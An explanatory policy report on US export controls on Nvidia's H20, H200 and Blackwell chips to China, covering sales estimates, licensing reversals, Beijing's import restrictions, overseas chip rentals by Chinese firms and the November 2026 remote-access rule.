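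The H20 has more memory than it can use well when running small models. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* simulated 180 variants of the chip running a model with 8 billion parameters. The best-value variant had 104 processor blocks and four memory stacks instead of six, and it produced 33% more text at 25% lower cost. If the extra blocks had raised the TPP in proportion, Nvidia could not have sold that design freely in China.

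### Why it is poor for training

Training processes large batches of text at once, so its speed depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, and the H20 does arithmetic at 15% of the H800's speed. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in 54 days on 2,048 H800s. If H20s ran at the same fraction of their peak speed as the H800s did, 2,048 of them would take about a year, and finishing in 54 days would require about 13,700 H20s. At typical prices of $12,000 for an H20 and $30,000 for an H800, the H20s would cost about $164 million, compared with $61 million for the H800s. The buyer would also have to house, power and connect almost seven times as many chips.

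Large models can be trained on H20s, with drawbacks, and Tencent may have done so. IFP points to Tencent's published code for Hunyuan-Large, which mentions H20s, though its instructions cover only fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model). IFP argued from this that Tencent had probably broken a separate US rule, which forbids supplying chips for a Chinese "supercomputer" above 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations a second) at 32-bit precision. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach that limit, and that training Hunyuan-Large on fewer would have taken four to nine months.

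This evidence is circumstantial. The count of 2,700 is also based on the H20's speed in TF32, a shortened number format that Nvidia offers for AI work. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations a second, the limit would be about 4,500 chips.

### How many Nvidia sold

Nvidia does not publish unit sales by chip, so the counts are estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates sales by dividing Nvidia's revenue by reported prices. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch's data to count Chinese purchases. The last column converts the counts to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed.

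| Chip | Sold until | Estimated number | Price per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | $10,000–15,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | $25,000–35,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | $10,000–15,000 | 224,000 |

The count is less precise than it looks, because an error in the assumed price changes it by a similar proportion. A bigger problem is that the conversion to H100-equivalents leaves out memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same H20s match about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the figure in the table. The higher figure is the better starting point for estimating how much text China's H20s can generate.

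Sales of the H20 began slowly. In 2024 distributors were selling it for roughly 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), while Huawei's Ascend 910B could cost more than 120,000 yuan, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions* in Tom's Hardware. The same article quotes Patel as saying that the H20 cost more to make than an H100 and sold for half the price. Demand then picked up. *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China*, also in Tom's Hardware, reported one analyst's estimate of 50% growth a quarter.

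The rush for H20s by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others in early 2025 ended when the US government began requiring a licence on 9 April. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter to 27 April, all made before the requirement. It could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. These figures add up to $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion of orders in press reports. If they describe the same orders, Chinese firms received less than a third of what they had asked for. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, less than the $5.5 billion it had first announced. It said in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that it had sold the H20 with the previous administration's approval and that the chip had no market outside China.

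### Did these chips undermine the controls?

The case against allowing H800 sales to China is strong. The chip gave Chinese developers the H100's arithmetic speed for most of 2023, and its slower chip-to-chip links did not prevent DeepSeek from training V3 on it. BIS abandoned the 2022 threshold after a year.

People disagree much more about the H20. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues for selling it. He describes it as a chip for deploying AI and says that a country with nothing better could not build a competitive frontier model. He adds that US policy had aimed to stop China from developing frontier AI, not to hold back its general growth, so a ban on inference chips would signal a much broader aim.

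By these figures, his claim holds only for the largest models. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, lasting 54 days, would occupy less than 1% of the H20s that China bought. A run with a hundred times as many operations would need about 1.4 million H20s, nearly all of them, to finish in the same time.

Opponents reply that deployment and development are no longer clearly separate. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that inference now helps advance AI capabilities as well as spread them. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training adjusts the model towards the better ones. Writing the attempts is inference, which the H20 does well. IFP adds that models generate training data for other models, and that reasoning models give better answers when they use more computing power at inference.

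Nvidia argues that Chinese firms that can buy its chips will keep writing software for them and so remain dependent on Nvidia, while firms that cannot will pay for Huawei's development instead. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

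Nvidia's falling market share in China fits this account. The research firm IDC put it at 55% in 2025, compared with the 95% that Nvidia says it had before the sanctions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. But Beijing was also pressing companies to buy domestic chips, and the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to that pressure and how much to the US restrictions.

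Critics of the sales doubt that Chinese suppliers could have filled the gap. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimates that the total AI computing power Huawei produces in 2025 would be only about 5% of Nvidia's, even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates. On that view, Huawei could sell every chip it made with or without competition from the H20, so each H20 added to China's supply. IFP expects Beijing to keep subsidising domestic chips and requiring firms to buy them, regardless of what Washington allows.

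The critics' argument is stronger for 2024 and 2025, because Chinese chips were in short supply and an extra H20 mostly added computing capacity. The dependence argument concerns a longer period. It becomes stronger if Chinese factories can eventually meet demand for chips, because buyers could then choose between Nvidia and Huawei, and the software they already use would influence their choice.

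## Licences from Washington and permission from Beijing

Chinese firms that want a competitive Nvidia accelerator now need the US Commerce Department to license the export and Chinese officials to allow the import. Washington licensed sales of the H20 in August 2025 and of the much faster H200 in February 2026, but Beijing blocked nearly all of them. Beijing began to relent in the summer of 2026, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in Deccan Chronicle, reports that Nvidia was no longer shipping them by mid-November.

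### The route of an H200 order

Reuters reported in January 2026 that Nvidia was asking Chinese customers to pay for H200s in full and in advance, with no right to cancel, claim a refund or change the order. Neither Washington nor Beijing had let any H200s through at that point, so the buyer took the first risk.

Nvidia then applies to BIS, which consults other departments, including Defense and State. The licences cover small amounts for specific customers, so a licence for Tencent is of no use to Alibaba. Under the rule that BIS issued in January 2026, an application gets a case-by-case review only if it meets several conditions:

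- The chip is on sale in the United States, and the exporter certifies that the Chinese order will not leave American customers short.
- The total processing performance (TPP) shipped to China stays within half of what American customers have received of the same product. Every H200 has the same TPP, so China can have one for every two that go to American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips to confirm their performance.
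- The buyer screens its own customers and keeps the chips away from military users.

The testing condition also lets the US government collect a tariff on the chips. They would normally go straight from Taiwan to China, but the licences require them to go through the United States for inspection first. Nvidia said in its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026 that they incur a 25% tariff on entry. President Trump set this tariff in January 2026 and exempted chips for American data centres, so it falls mainly on chips passing through. Reuters had put the price of an H200 at about $27,000, which would make the tariff up to $6,750 a chip. Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of this on to its customers.

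After the inspection, Chinese officials decide case by case which firms may import H200s and how many. Chinese customs can hold the chips at the border even when the US paperwork is complete. The buyer may also have to install most of them outside the mainland.

### Two reversals on the H20

From April 2025, Nvidia needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, although the published thresholds were not based on either measure. After writing off $4.5 billion, Nvidia sold some of the stock outside China, for a benefit of $180 million (Fortune, 2025).

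The Trump administration changed course in July as part of a truce in its trade war with China, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, that the government had begun reviewing licences in late July. A few Chinese customers had received them, but Nvidia had shipped nothing. (Nvidia's financial years run almost a year ahead of the calendar.)

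In August the administration also announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the August call that the government had not published a regulation codifying the arrangement. The 25% payment on the H200 avoids part of this problem because it is formally an import duty.

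The 15% hardly mattered, because Nvidia sold few H20s under the August licences. It had estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of them in the quarter to October 2025 if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. It sold about $50 million, and the large orders it had hoped for never came, according to a summary of its November call by the software firm VectorShift. In the management's discussion section of its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia put total H20 revenue under the licences at about $60 million. The government's 15% of that would have been $9 million. At $12,000 a chip, the revenue represents about 5,000 H20s, compared with the estimated 1.5 million that Chinese firms had bought before April 2025.

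### How Beijing discouraged purchases

On 31 July 2025, just as the licences were becoming available, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20 that would let an outsider track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any.

Chinese officials' suspicion of the chips arose from bills proposed in the US Congress that would require advanced chips to report their location, as a defence against smuggling. None of the bills had become law, but Nvidia told investors that China's public questions about vulnerabilities had followed these proposals and had discouraged customers from buying.

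Remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, seem to have increased Beijing's opposition to the H20. In July he said that the United States was not selling China its best chips and that it wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found this insulting and that regulators then pressed companies to avoid the chip.

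In September the internet regulator went further and told firms including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to the Financial Times. Some companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips. The chip needed no American licence, so Beijing's objection was enough to end the sales.

The same month, China's antitrust authority published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the terms on which China approved its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Nvidia had to treat Chinese customers fairly, and the authority found that it had discriminated against them by offering them only degraded products, as US law required. On that reasoning, Nvidia could not comply with the export controls without breaking its commitments in China. The finding exposes the company to fines and to limits on its business there.

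In November 2025, Reuters reported the broadest measure, guidance from Chinese authorities requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. How many data centres the guidance covers depends on what counts as state funding, because local governments help pay for many that private companies run.

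Demand for Nvidia chips nevertheless persists among bodies close to the state. *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts, investment plans and company disclosures, identified projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) built around restricted Nvidia processors. Local governments back some of the projects, and the users include universities and regional computing centres. The total is a poor guide to the number of chips because it includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never be carried out. The local backing suggests that local officials don't always share the central government's priorities.

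Beijing has several motives, and they are hard to separate. The security worry may be sincere, because Washington has cut off supplies at short notice more than once and some members of Congress want tracking features in the chips. Beijing also has an industrial motive. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News. But a complete ban would slow Chinese firms that are now competing with American developers. Case-by-case approval lets officials relieve the worst shortages without opening the market.

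### The H200: a year of partial permissions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received a 25% cut. The administration argued that the H200 was a generation behind the best American chips, and that sales would bring in money and keep Chinese developers using American technology. Opponents pointed out that it was far more powerful than the H20, which the administration had restricted eight months earlier.

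Chinese buyers responded quickly. Reuters reported at the end of December that they had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. At $27,000 each, these orders would be worth $54 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had valued the whole Chinese market for data-centre chips at $50 billion a year.

The first obstacle came from China. In mid-January 2026, the same week that BIS issued its rule, Chinese customs told its agents that the H200 was not permitted, according to Reuters. Officials also called in technology companies and told them to buy the chip only when necessary. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally approved ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s. It then reported that DeepSeek had also received conditional approval.

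These approvals did not lead to deliveries for months. Washington granted its first H200 licence in February, and Nvidia wrote in its annual report that month that it had earned nothing from the programme and did not know "whether any imports will be allowed into China". By July the US government had licensed a wider group of buyers, but Li (2026) described the deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year for H200 stock and components it no longer expected to need.

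Beijing let in the first significant H200 deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. As James (2026) understood it in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US licences allowed each firm up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that these were to go to Hong Kong, which cannot supply enough electricity. With its share of a server, an H200 draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 130 megawatts before cooling. That is over forty times the consumption of High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 A100s.

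In its outlook for the quarter to October, published on 26 August, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported this forecast alongside the first shipments. Licensed sales to China instead brought in $2.4 billion, or 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

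On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive after Huang's departure, told analysts that Nvidia's guidance again included no such sales. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) lists the same assumption in its summary of the results. The August forecast of zero had turned out wrong, so another zero proves little by itself, but the November statement is stronger because Nvidia had stopped shipping.

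The reason for the halt is less clear. BIS had not withdrawn the January rule, so the legal route remained open. Technopolis News presents the halt as Nvidia's choice, made as its board set up a committee on national security and export controls, but also reports that Beijing had been refusing most deliveries. Nvidia had little reason to pay a 25% tariff on chips that Beijing might turn away, especially when buyers elsewhere wanted all the newer chips it could make.

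### Ordered, licensed and delivered

Press reports often mix up three quantities: what Chinese firms asked for, what Washington allowed, and what arrived. For both chips they differ enormously.

| | H20, from August 2025 | H200, from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | No reliable total; the large orders Nvidia hoped for did not come | More than 2 million for 2026, according to Reuters |
| Licensed by Washington | Certain customers; no published total | Up to 100,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent; other buyers too, with no published total |
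| Approved by Beijing | Sales restricted | More than 400,000 conditionally in January 2026, according to Reuters; case-by-case imports from August |
| Sold and shipped | About $60 million, or some 5,000 chips | $2.4 billion from August to October and less than $0.9 billion in the quarter before; perhaps 90,000 to 120,000 chips |
| Position in December 2026 | No sales | No shipments |

The H200 count in the table is estimated from revenue. At $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion is about 89,000 chips. In the quarter to 26 July, shipments of the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200, made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue. That is at most $890 million, or another 33,000 chips, and the true number may be close to zero. The revenue could also include other Hopper products, in which case fewer H200s arrived.

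Even the upper estimate is about 6% of what Chinese firms had ordered. Inflated orders may explain some of the gap, because buyers that expect to receive only part of an order have reason to ask for more. The demand for full payment in advance would have discouraged this, but Reuters reported that demand only after the figure of 2 million.

The 89,000 chips delivered would make more than forty clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3. Neither ByteDance nor Tencent has published how many of the chips are idle in Hong Kong for lack of electricity, so it is unclear how much of this capacity is working.

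### Blackwell chips and the summits

Neither government's concessions extended to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. In August 2025 Trump suggested he might allow a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance. After meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, he said they had not discussed Blackwell, and in November he said he would keep the most advanced chips for American customers. His H200 announcement excluded both Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. The January rule sets a TPP limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review. Nvidia's standard Blackwell chip, the B200, reaches about 36,000, so BIS still applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for it.

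Trump and Xi met again in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November, but neither meeting is known to have produced an agreement on chip sales. Beijing had started to admit H200s in August, possibly to improve the atmosphere before the talks, and the September meeting might have eased later deliveries. Neither effect can be checked, because Nvidia does not publish monthly sales. If there was one, it ended by mid-November.

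The July 2025 reversal on Nvidia's H20 chip is still the clearest case of diplomacy changing sales policy. The United States agreed to grant licences as part of a truce, but Nvidia then sold almost no H20s because Chinese regulators had their own objections to the chip.

### Bills in Congress

Many members of Congress think licensed sales are a mistake and have tried to take some of the decision away from the president. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia objected that it could let private parties review and overturn the administration's licensing decisions. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill it passed in December.

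Other proposals followed the H200 decision. The SAFE Chips Act, which senators from both parties introduced in December 2025, would require the Commerce Department for 30 months to refuse licences for chips better than those China could already buy. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block chip exports, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by a wide margin in January 2026. The same month, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to cloud services. Congress was still considering that bill when Nvidia filed its report in August.

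These bills can affect purchases without becoming law. A Chinese firm that orders a chip for delivery in nine months has to consider whether Congress will have banned it by then. Nvidia told investors that draft bills had already hurt its business, citing the backdoor affair as its example.

### Planning around two governments

Uncertainty does the most harm to buyers who must commit money long before they know the outcome. A little over eleven months passed between Trump's announcement on the H200 and Nvidia's statement that it had stopped shipping. Nvidia notes in its annual report that manufacturing lead times for some products have exceeded twelve months. A firm that waited for clear permission from both governments before ordering could easily have seen shipments stop before its chips were ready. Ordering at once, on the terms Reuters described, meant tying up cash for at least seven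 months with no assurance of delivery.

The data centre adds to the difficulty because its operator has to reserve power and floor space and buy network equipment before the accelerators arrive. A hall laid out for Nvidia servers may not suit Chinese ones, and the software also differs, so a team cannot simply switch chips when a shipment fails. Large groups can afford to plan for both and use whichever arrives, but a start-up that spends its money on an H200 order may have none left for an alternative.

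Nvidia's caution prolongs shortages. It has twice written off stock meant for China, and it now assumes in its planning that it will sell none there. In August it said that it could not offer a competitive data-centre product for wide distribution in China with approval from both Washington and Beijing. If both governments did approve one, Chinese buyers would still have to wait, because Nvidia would have committed its memory and factory capacity to other customers and would need to secure more.

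## Renting Nvidia chips in other countries

A Chinese firm needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments to buy an H200 in 2026. Until 19 November, it could rent one in Malaysia without either government's permission, or rent a Blackwell chip that the US would not license for export to China.

US export law restricts the delivery of chips, but a firm that rents chips never receives them. It sends data and instructions to someone else's machine and gets results back. BIS reasoned the same way about software. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* cites the agency's position that a company was not exporting anything when it let foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they could not download the code.

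Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that renting Nvidia chips was legal even inside the United States. He thinks Chinese firms mostly chose other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

### How a lease works

*Remote Access Security Act*, a guide by the data-centre contractor Introl, outlines how the arrangement works. Nvidia sells chips to an authorised partner in a permitted country, and the partner installs them in a data centre there. A Chinese company then rents time on the chips and trains its models remotely.

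These rentals often involve several companies. One may own the building, power supply and cooling, while another owns the servers. The server owner is often a "neocloud", a young cloud company that specialises in AI chips. The Chinese group usually signs through a subsidiary outside China. ByteDance, for example, used a Singapore company called Spring to rent more than 2,000 B200s in Norway from Nscale, a British neocloud. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US share listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer.

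Such leases are much longer than ordinary cloud rentals, which customers can end within hours. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. The operator borrows to buy the chips, and lenders want to see a committed tenant, so the Chinese firm is in effect commissioning a data centre that it may not own.

Renting chips abroad can be reasonably priced. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, or $80,000 a chip. That is about $1.80 per chip-hour if the lease runs for five years, or about $3.00 if it runs for three. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, which has less than half the arithmetic speed of a B200.

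Before November 2026, the companies that sold and operated the chips bore almost all the legal risk, because export rules apply to whoever ships or transfers an item. The Chinese firms renting the chips faced a commercial risk. If an operator lost its chip supply or its right to serve Chinese customers, its Chinese tenants lost their compute and had no hardware to fall back on.

### The documented cases

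ByteDance has the largest known programme. In June 2024 Malaysia's trade minister said that the company would invest about 10 billion ringgit ($2.1 billion) in an AI hub in Malaysia and a further 1.5 billion ringgit to expand its data centres in Johor. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance also planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a neocloud founded in Singapore, and that the hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion. Nvidia responded that the export rules are designed to allow companies to build and run clouds outside China.

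It isn't clear how much of the Aolani plan has gone ahead. Aolani (2026) announced in September that it would install 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000. That implies a total of about 26,000 before the new order, fewer than ByteDance alone reportedly wanted. Aolani said the deal with Nvidia included revenue sharing and credit support, but did not name ByteDance as a customer.

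Tencent's Japanese capacity belongs to Datasection, a small Tokyo-listed company with a data centre in Osaka. The Financial Times reported that Tencent got access to it through an intermediary. A year later, it reported that Nscale had about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, and that Tencent would use 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relays that story, which relies on unnamed sources. Tencent has not hidden that it rents abroad. It said in November 2026 that the new US rule "sets everyone back in China", according to Chan.

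Smaller firms, such as the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, can use the same route. The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips, in servers worth roughly $100 million, to a data centre in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought the servers, and INF Tech rented them to train models for finance and science. INF Tech told the newspaper that it did no military research and complied with US export controls.

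Reporters have established that Alibaba rents Nvidia chips abroad, but not how many. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. It said the practice had grown since Washington restricted exports of the H20 that April.

The last column of the table gives each case in H100-equivalents, counting every Blackwell chip as a B200, which has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100.

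| Tenant | Operator and country | Chips | Reported value | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200 (planned) | Over $2.5 billion of hardware | 82,000 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | Over 2,000 B200 | Part of about $3 billion | 4,600 |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | 15,000 B200 | $1.2 billion | 34,000 |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300 | Part of about $3 billion | 14,000 |
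| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell | About $100 million of servers | 5,200 |

The cases that reporters have identified come to about 140,000 H100-equivalents, and some of the chips may not be running yet. Estimates of the total are far higher. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chan reports that IFP estimated in October that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If the 2026 figure is right, the identified cases make up only about a seventh of the total. The rest is inferred from data-centre construction and chip sales, and no outsider can see who uses a given machine.

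### Which work goes abroad

Training is the easiest work to move abroad because the developer only has to send the data out once and bring the model back. At four bytes a token, the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V3 would take up about 59 terabytes. A dedicated link of 10 gigabits a second could send them abroad in 13 hours and return the finished model, at one byte per parameter, in nine minutes.

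Images and video are much bulkier, and many firms have slower connections. The Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 60 hard drives in their suitcases, holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers in Malaysia. Sending the data over a connection of 100 megabits a second would have taken 74 days. The engineers later carried the results home.

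Distance adds a delay that is small for most purposes. Beijing is about 4,400 kilometres from Johor, so a signal in optical fibre needs at least 44 milliseconds for the round trip, and real cables take longer routes. A chatbot user would hardly notice a tenth of a second before the answer starts. But the delay rules out splitting an ordinary training run between China and Malaysia, because chips training the same model exchange results far more often than once per round trip.

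Chinese data law is a bigger obstacle to serving Chinese users from chips abroad than physical distance is. Under rules from March 2024, a company must pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad the personal information of more than a million people in a year, or any data the state classes as "important". The popular Chinese assistants have far more than a million users, whose conversations with them are full of personal details. A developer can avoid the rules by removing everything that identifies a person, but this is hard to do reliably with free text.

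Firms therefore train general models abroad on public text and use foreign capacity to serve foreign customers, such as TikTok's users and Alibaba Cloud's international clients. They use computing capacity in China to serve Chinese users and to fine-tune models on Chinese clients' data. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek was an exception because it had enough Nvidia chips from before the bans to train in China.

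Leasing chips abroad can only partly relieve the shortage. Moving training out of China frees chips there for inference, but most inference, which is growing fastest, has to stay in the country. This split between training abroad and inference in China is also why Tencent expects the November rule to delay its next model more than its existing services.

### Power, water and land

Johor became the centre of this trade partly because Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 to save electricity and land, and has rationed them since. Johor has cheaper land and is close enough to use Singapore's undersea cables.

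The state has also begun to limit new data centres. Its data-centre committee rejected nearly 30% of applications in its first months in 2024, mainly to protect water and power supplies. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026), a New York Times report in Portuguese translation, describes American and Chinese technology companies spending billions of dollars in Malaysia at the same time and straining local resources. Chinese tenants are thus competing with American companies for electricity.

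Aolani signed letters of intent for 500 megawatts in Malaysia from the second half of 2027, on top of about 80 megawatts committed in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). In September, Aolani announced 48,000 chips in about 100 megawatts of capacity. At that ratio, 500 megawatts would support about 240,000 chips. The letters do not oblige anyone to build, however, and Aolani signed them four weeks before the US government changed the rules.

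### Early attempts to regulate renting

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have constrained leasing indirectly. It would have limited most countries, including Malaysia, to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s over three years unless the operator had special approval, leaving little for Chinese tenants. It also put the parameters of the most powerful unpublished models on the control list, so a Chinese firm that trained such a model in Johor could have needed a licence to send it to China.

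On 13 May 2025, the day it abandoned the rule, BIS issued guidance warning cloud providers and their suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training still needed no licence. The guidance also listed warning signs, such as a customer that would not say where its data centre was. A provider that did not ask what a model was for was unlikely to learn anything that would trigger the licence requirement.

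Malaysia acted two months later, under American pressure. Since 14 July 2025, anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance US-origin AI chips from Malaysia has had to get a permit and notify the government 30 days ahead. The rule did nothing to discourage renting, because leased chips stay in the country.

Singapore has no rule against such rentals either. Its government said in 2025 that it was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But it said it expected companies to take those controls into account and would not tolerate firms using Singapore to evade them. ByteDance's lease through Spring did not count as evasion under the law at the time.

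The main proposal in Congress is the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of any controlled item through the internet or a cloud service. BIS could then require licences and punish providers, including those in the United States. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version on 12 January 2026, and senators from both parties have sponsored a companion bill, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

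A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Providers have little commercial reason to report their largest customers.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's rule of 19 November limits how much compute a data centre can supply to Chinese companies without a licence. BIS relied on its existing power over shipments rather than waiting for Congress. The limit is 12 million units of aggregate TPP, or about 330 B200s. The smallest lease in the table is six times as large.

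Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the limit hard to avoid. Data centres that share workloads over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between connected buildings. The rule also applies if an operator imports chips for one customer and later gives a Chinese company access to them. The wording suggests that all the Chinese tenants at a site count towards the same total. A firm could still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites, which would be enough for inference and small experiments but not for a large training run.

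The rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licensing. It has one large exemption, for recommendation systems used by online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This helps ByteDance, which needs a lot of compute to choose videos for TikTok's users. It also makes the rule harder to enforce, because chips running recommendation systems can be switched to training language models.

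Chinese firms can apparently still rent Nvidia chips inside the United States. The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, and Tan points out that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export. Closing that route would probably require the Remote Access Security Act.

Operators with existing leases will "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words, if they miss the February deadline for a licence. BIS also made claims about the legality of past leases, so operators that relied on the agency's old opinions may worry about leases they signed years ago. Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

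Lenders reacted within a week. Four loans totalling $7.8 billion, for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Banks are asking for clauses on export controls before they lend, but nobody has reported a cancelled deal.

A tenant can also lose its capacity because of problems with its suppliers. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over diverted chips, on the Entity List with six other Southeast Asian firms. DayOne, a large data-centre operator, then ended its relationship with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit (Malaysiakini, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*, 2026). Any customer renting from that unit would have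 to find chips elsewhere, even if it had done nothing wrong.

Alibaba opened its sixth Malaysian data centre in November, the third in a Johor cloud region that began operating in June. ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) reports that the company aims to replace foreign AI chips. The headquarters rule bars Alibaba from installing restricted Nvidia chips in its own data centres, but it can install accelerators it designed itself.

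### Should Washington close the route?

Supporters of closing the rental loophole argue that a ban on sales seems to achieve little if it allows rental, because a model trained on rented Blackwell chips is as good as one trained on chips the firm owns. Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a path of least resistance for firms that cannot import chips.

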